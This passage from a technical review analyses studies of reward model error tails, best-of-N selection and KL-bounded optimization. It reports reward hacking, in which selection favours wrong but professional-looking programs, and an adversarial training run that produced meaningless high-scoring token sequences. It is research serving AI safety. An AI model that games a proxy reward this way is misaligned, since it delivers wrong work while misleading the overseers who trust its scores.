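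The Pythia-based model's scores looked normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The exponential plot of those Starling scores curved toward a light tail, and the Hill estimate never settled at a positive value, which it would do for a power law. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. An estimate of 0.20 is weak evidence of a power law, since the 200 largest of 10,000 normally distributed values give about 0.16.

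Kwa and colleagues call this case ambiguous and give more weight to the Llama texts, because a chat model is a more plausible reference policy than random tokens. But a kind of text absent from all 16,000 samples could account for as many as one in 5,300 of Llama's outputs, at 95% confidence.

To look further into the tail, they ran a search called Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, its best text had a score of 2.24. Llama's log-probability for that text was −1,339.7. A policy that produces it 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama has a KL divergence of about

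0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats.

In return, the mean score rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019 points, where 0.3329 is the average score of Llama's own texts. The paper reports a gain of 0.0257, which is what you get by adding the two scores instead of subtracting them, so it probably contains a sign error. Either gain is tiny. A policy that used the same 13.35 nats to sample only from the top 1.6 millionths of Llama's score distribution would produce texts that all score at least 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, if the scores are normal.

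The search found no way to exploit Starling at low KL divergence, but the divergence was calculated for only a single text, not for all the texts that share its flaw. Kwa and colleagues also note that they searched a small part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors

The inference from light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors works if error and true value are independent. The proxy reward is the true value plus the error, so under independence its moment-generating function is the product of theirs, and the logarithms add:

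ψᵣ(λ) = ψ(λ) + ψᵥ(λ),

where ψᵣ is the log-MGF of the proxy reward and ψᵥ that of the true value. By Jensen's inequality, ψᵥ(λ) is at least λμ, where μ is the mean true value. Hence

ψ(λ) ≤ ψᵣ(λ) − λμ.

This is the earlier bound from unlabelled scores, with the lowest possible true value replaced by the mean true value. It would be very useful because a developer can estimate ψᵣ from millions of scores and μ from a few hundred labels.

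Without independence, the inference can fail completely, as with the invented accusation, whose score may be quite ordinary. In general, an error above x requires either a proxy reward above x/2 or a true value below −x/2, and the scores give information only about the first. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes the missing condition precise:

ψ(λ) ≤ ½ψᵣ(2λ) + ½ × (log-MGF of minus the true value, at 2λ).

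Light-tailed scores therefore guarantee light-tailed errors if the true value also has a light lower tail, meaning that disastrous outputs become rarer quickly enough as their severity grows. Checking this condition requires labels and is as hard as the original problem.

Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds. They cite experiments from 2023 in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized hard against small reward models and the true reward eventually fell. This should not have happened if the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that error and true value depend on each other. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models in the 2023 experiments had heavier-tailed errors.

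### Reward models that prefer wrong programs

Gui and colleagues took their main data from PPE, a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt and a correctness label for every response. It covers five tasks: two sets of difficult questions, a mathematics set, a test of following instructions, and MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. They scored the responses with 13 reward models, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

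The tail excess for each combination is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses minus the share among all 32. It was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, meaning that the highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the full set.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best number of candidates | Accuracy lost by choosing from 32 instead (percentage points) |
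|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 7B | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus 7B | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |

After a correction for multiple tests, capping the number of candidates still gave a significant gain for four of the six reward models, but not for InternLM2 1.8B or Skywork Llama 8B.

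The first row is the most informative for judging errors by scores. It shows the same Starling model whose scores for Llama's texts looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues, yet it has the worst tail of all 65 combinations. The two studies used different texts and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. But the light-tailed scores in one study clearly did not keep Starling from selecting worse programs in the other.

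Compared with other wrong programs, those with high scores were about 13% longer and more likely to parse, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. Gui and colleagues caution that these are correlations, but the pattern is consistent with a reward model that favours a professional appearance.

The tail excess also depends on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus 7B, it was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For each of the other five reward models in the table, the sign also varied across the four language models that wrote the programs. A developer therefore cannot rely on an estimate made with another model's outputs.

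### Which statistics predict the failures

Gui and colleagues then tested whether a developer could predict where to cap the number of candidates, N. They split the prompts of each combination in two, chose a cap with one half and measured its benefit on the other. The cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on a set of science questions.

They compared three predictors by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen case where the cap helped above a randomly chosen case where it did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

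| Predictor | Needs labels? | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | Yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy (how often a correct answer scores above an incorrect one) | Yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the top scores | No | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Nine positive cases are too few to tell which of the first two predictors is better. Measuring the tail specifically therefore added little predictive power here, perhaps because the reward models with bad tails on MBPP+ also ranked programs badly overall. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues, however, selection got worse as N grew even though the reward model had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

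The third predictor is the only one a developer could compute without labels, and it did no better than guessing. This is direct evidence that the shape of the score distribution is a poor stand-in for the errors.

The caps raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on average in the six bad combinations, but by only 0.85 points across all 65. A softer rule, which picks high-ranked responses more often instead of always taking the top one, did almost as well.

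In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school-level ones, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received the question with each answer, accuracy never fell significantly as N grew to 256. When the reward model Tulu 3 8B received only the answers to the competition problems, the N with the highest accuracy dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy at N = 256 was 6 points below its peak.

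Most of that fall disappeared when they replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual chat format. The missing question was therefore not the only cause, and the changed format probably contributed. A developer who labels errors should format the reward model's input exactly as in training, since even a small difference can change which answers get the top scores.

### What larger pools reveal

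Choosing the best of 32 responses produces a distribution with a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the reference policy, and choosing the best of 256 produces one of at most 4.5 nats. The pools used by Gui and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about KL budgets of 8 or 10 nats. Gui and colleagues decline to estimate the tail of the score errors from 32 candidates.

Yano and colleagues used a dataset with 10,000 labelled responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. The problems were in mathematics and programming. They scored the responses with six reward models and compared the scores of correct and incorrect answers.

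Correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect answers in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean but incorrect answers had the larger variance. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, selecting for high scores in these cases helps at first but eventually favours incorrect answers.

The 71% figure probably overstates the danger. A large variance matters for selection only if it comes from the upper tail, and many of these distributions are skewed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed towards low values for all six reward models. Part of their extra variance therefore comes from answers with very low scores, which are never selected.

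Yano and colleagues report a more direct measure, the accuracy of best-of-N selection with the smallest Skywork reward model, both on all problems and on those where reward hacking occurs.

| Candidates, N | Largest KL divergence (nats) | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, problems with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.5 | 32.6% | 15.8% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 35.1% | 16.3% |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 36.1% | 15.1% |
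| 4,096 | 7.3 | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 37.3% | 3.7% |

A developer with 32 or even 256 responses would have seen no sign of the collapse on the affected problems. The collapse doesn't show in the average over all problems at any N, because gains on the other problems outweigh the losses.

Two features of the design exaggerate the decline in the last column. The column includes only problems where hacking occurs, so some decline is built in. Also, a sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 will usually contain the pool's highest-scoring response, so accuracy at N = 8,192 depends on roughly one response per problem. The fall from 16.3% to 10.3% between N = 256 and N = 4,096 is less sensitive to single responses.

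Even pools of 10,000 samples do not determine the form of the score tail. For one reward model, RAMO, Yano and colleagues fitted several distributions to the scores of correct answers by Pythia 12B and applied a goodness-of-fit test. A normal distribution passed in 47% of cases, a skewed normal in 74% and a skewed Student-t in 81%. The moment-generating function is finite at every λ for the skewed normal, but infinite at every λ above 0 for the skewed Student-t. Both distributions pass in most cases because the test depends mainly on the bulk of the data.

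### Tails that differ between prompts

Hsu and colleagues estimated a tail index separately for each prompt, again from proxy scores. They took 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following benchmark, and generated 1,024 responses to each. Their Hill-type estimator uses the 32 highest scores for each prompt, so each estimate has a relative standard error of about 18%.

The index κ, which is larger when more responses score near the maximum of 1, varied considerably between prompts. Under their model, κ = 0.1 means that about one response in 1,000 scores above 0.5, while κ = 1 means that half do.

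If errors vary as much between prompts as these scores do, a pooled tail may describe a few unusual prompts and fit the others badly. However, some of the variation may come from the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores for each prompt. Suppose the top scores for a prompt are all 0.1 below the maximum and the next score is 0.2 below it. The estimator gives κ = ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. Lowering every score for that prompt by 0.3 reduces κ to ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, but doesn't change the ranking of the responses or the margins between them.

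Hsu and colleagues used true values only to evaluate the responses that each selection rule chose. They tested three language models and four reward models on two mathematics sets and a set of multiple-choice questions. Best-of-N accuracy typically rose and then fell as N grew to 1,024, while the proxy score kept rising. Their rule, which selects more cautiously when κ is large, avoided most of the decline. This suggests that a score tail can help choose a selection rule, even if it does not measure the error.

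Hsu and colleagues found these declines on mathematics problems, whereas Gui and colleagues found no significant decline there when the reward models saw the question. The results may differ because the two studies used different reward models, Hsu and colleagues selected from up to four times as many candidates, and Gui and colleagues counted a decline only if it passed a statistical test.

### Scores under a deliberate attack

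Of the five studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues plots an empirical moment-generating function. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to raise the score that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave its outputs, using 5,000 prompts from real conversations and eight responses per prompt. The reward model received the token IDs of each response directly, without the prompt. The two models have different vocabularies, so the same ID can stand for different text in each. This let the language model find meaningless sequences that score highly.

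With a KL penalty, the average of exp(t × score) grew faster with t than it does for a standard normal variable. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the upper tail was less extreme, especially at order 4. Zhang and colleagues also decoded the sequences into text and scored the text with a second reward model. Under the KL penalty, this second score rose and then fell while the first kept rising. Under the Rényi penalties, the two tended to rise together and then level off.

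The plotted function differs from M(λ) for proxy error because it averages over outputs of the trained policies instead of the reference policy, and it uses scores without subtracting a true value. Subtracting the second reward model's score would not have given the true error, because that model is also a proxy. A comparison with the standard normal curve is hard to interpret unless the scores are standardized first, since a higher mean or wider spread raises the average of exp(t × score) even if the tail is light.

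The experiment does show how much the tail of the score distribution depends on the policy. Yano and colleagues scored ordinary mathematics answers by Pythia 12B with the same Skywork reward model, and the scores were almost perfectly symmetric, with a skewness of −0.03 for correct answers and −0.01 for incorrect ones. The attack produced a much heavier upper tail. Whether the attack's sequences matter for the exploitation bound depends on how often the reference policy generates them, which Zhang and colleagues did not set out to measure.

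The earlier experiment with stretched scores raised each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, so a score of 2 became 256 at the eighth power. Because the stretching was deliberate, the collapse under a KL penalty gives no estimate of how common heavy tails are.

### What the existing labels could give

A developer could estimate ψ(λ) directly from the two labelled datasets by calibrating the scores, subtracting the correctness labels to get the error e, and averaging exp(λe) over the responses. On MBPP+, programs that Starling scores higher are correct less often. Isotonic regression allows only non-decreasing curves, so it would give every program about the same calibrated score, equal to the overall share of correct programs.

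Suppose that share is 60%. Correct programs then have an error of −0.4 and incorrect ones an error of 0.6, so

M(λ) = 0.6·exp(−0.4λ) + 0.4·exp(0.6λ).

The moment-generating function is easy to estimate here because the largest error occurs in 40% of the responses. The dataset has about 16,000 labelled programs for the task, which would be enough even with a large design effect from the 507 prompts. The resulting bound is 0.22 at a budget of 0.1 nats. It reaches its maximum of 0.6 at ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, which is enough for a policy to produce nothing but incorrect programs.

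The bound is therefore reliable but very pessimistic for selection by Starling's scores. Choosing the best of 32 programs gives a KL divergence of up to 2.5 nats. At that divergence the bound allows a loss of 60 percentage points, while the measured loss was 16.5 points.

Such an estimate would also mix the errors of four reference policies. The labels record only whether a program passes its tests, so the estimate could not distinguish a program that returns a wrong number from one that deletes the user's files.
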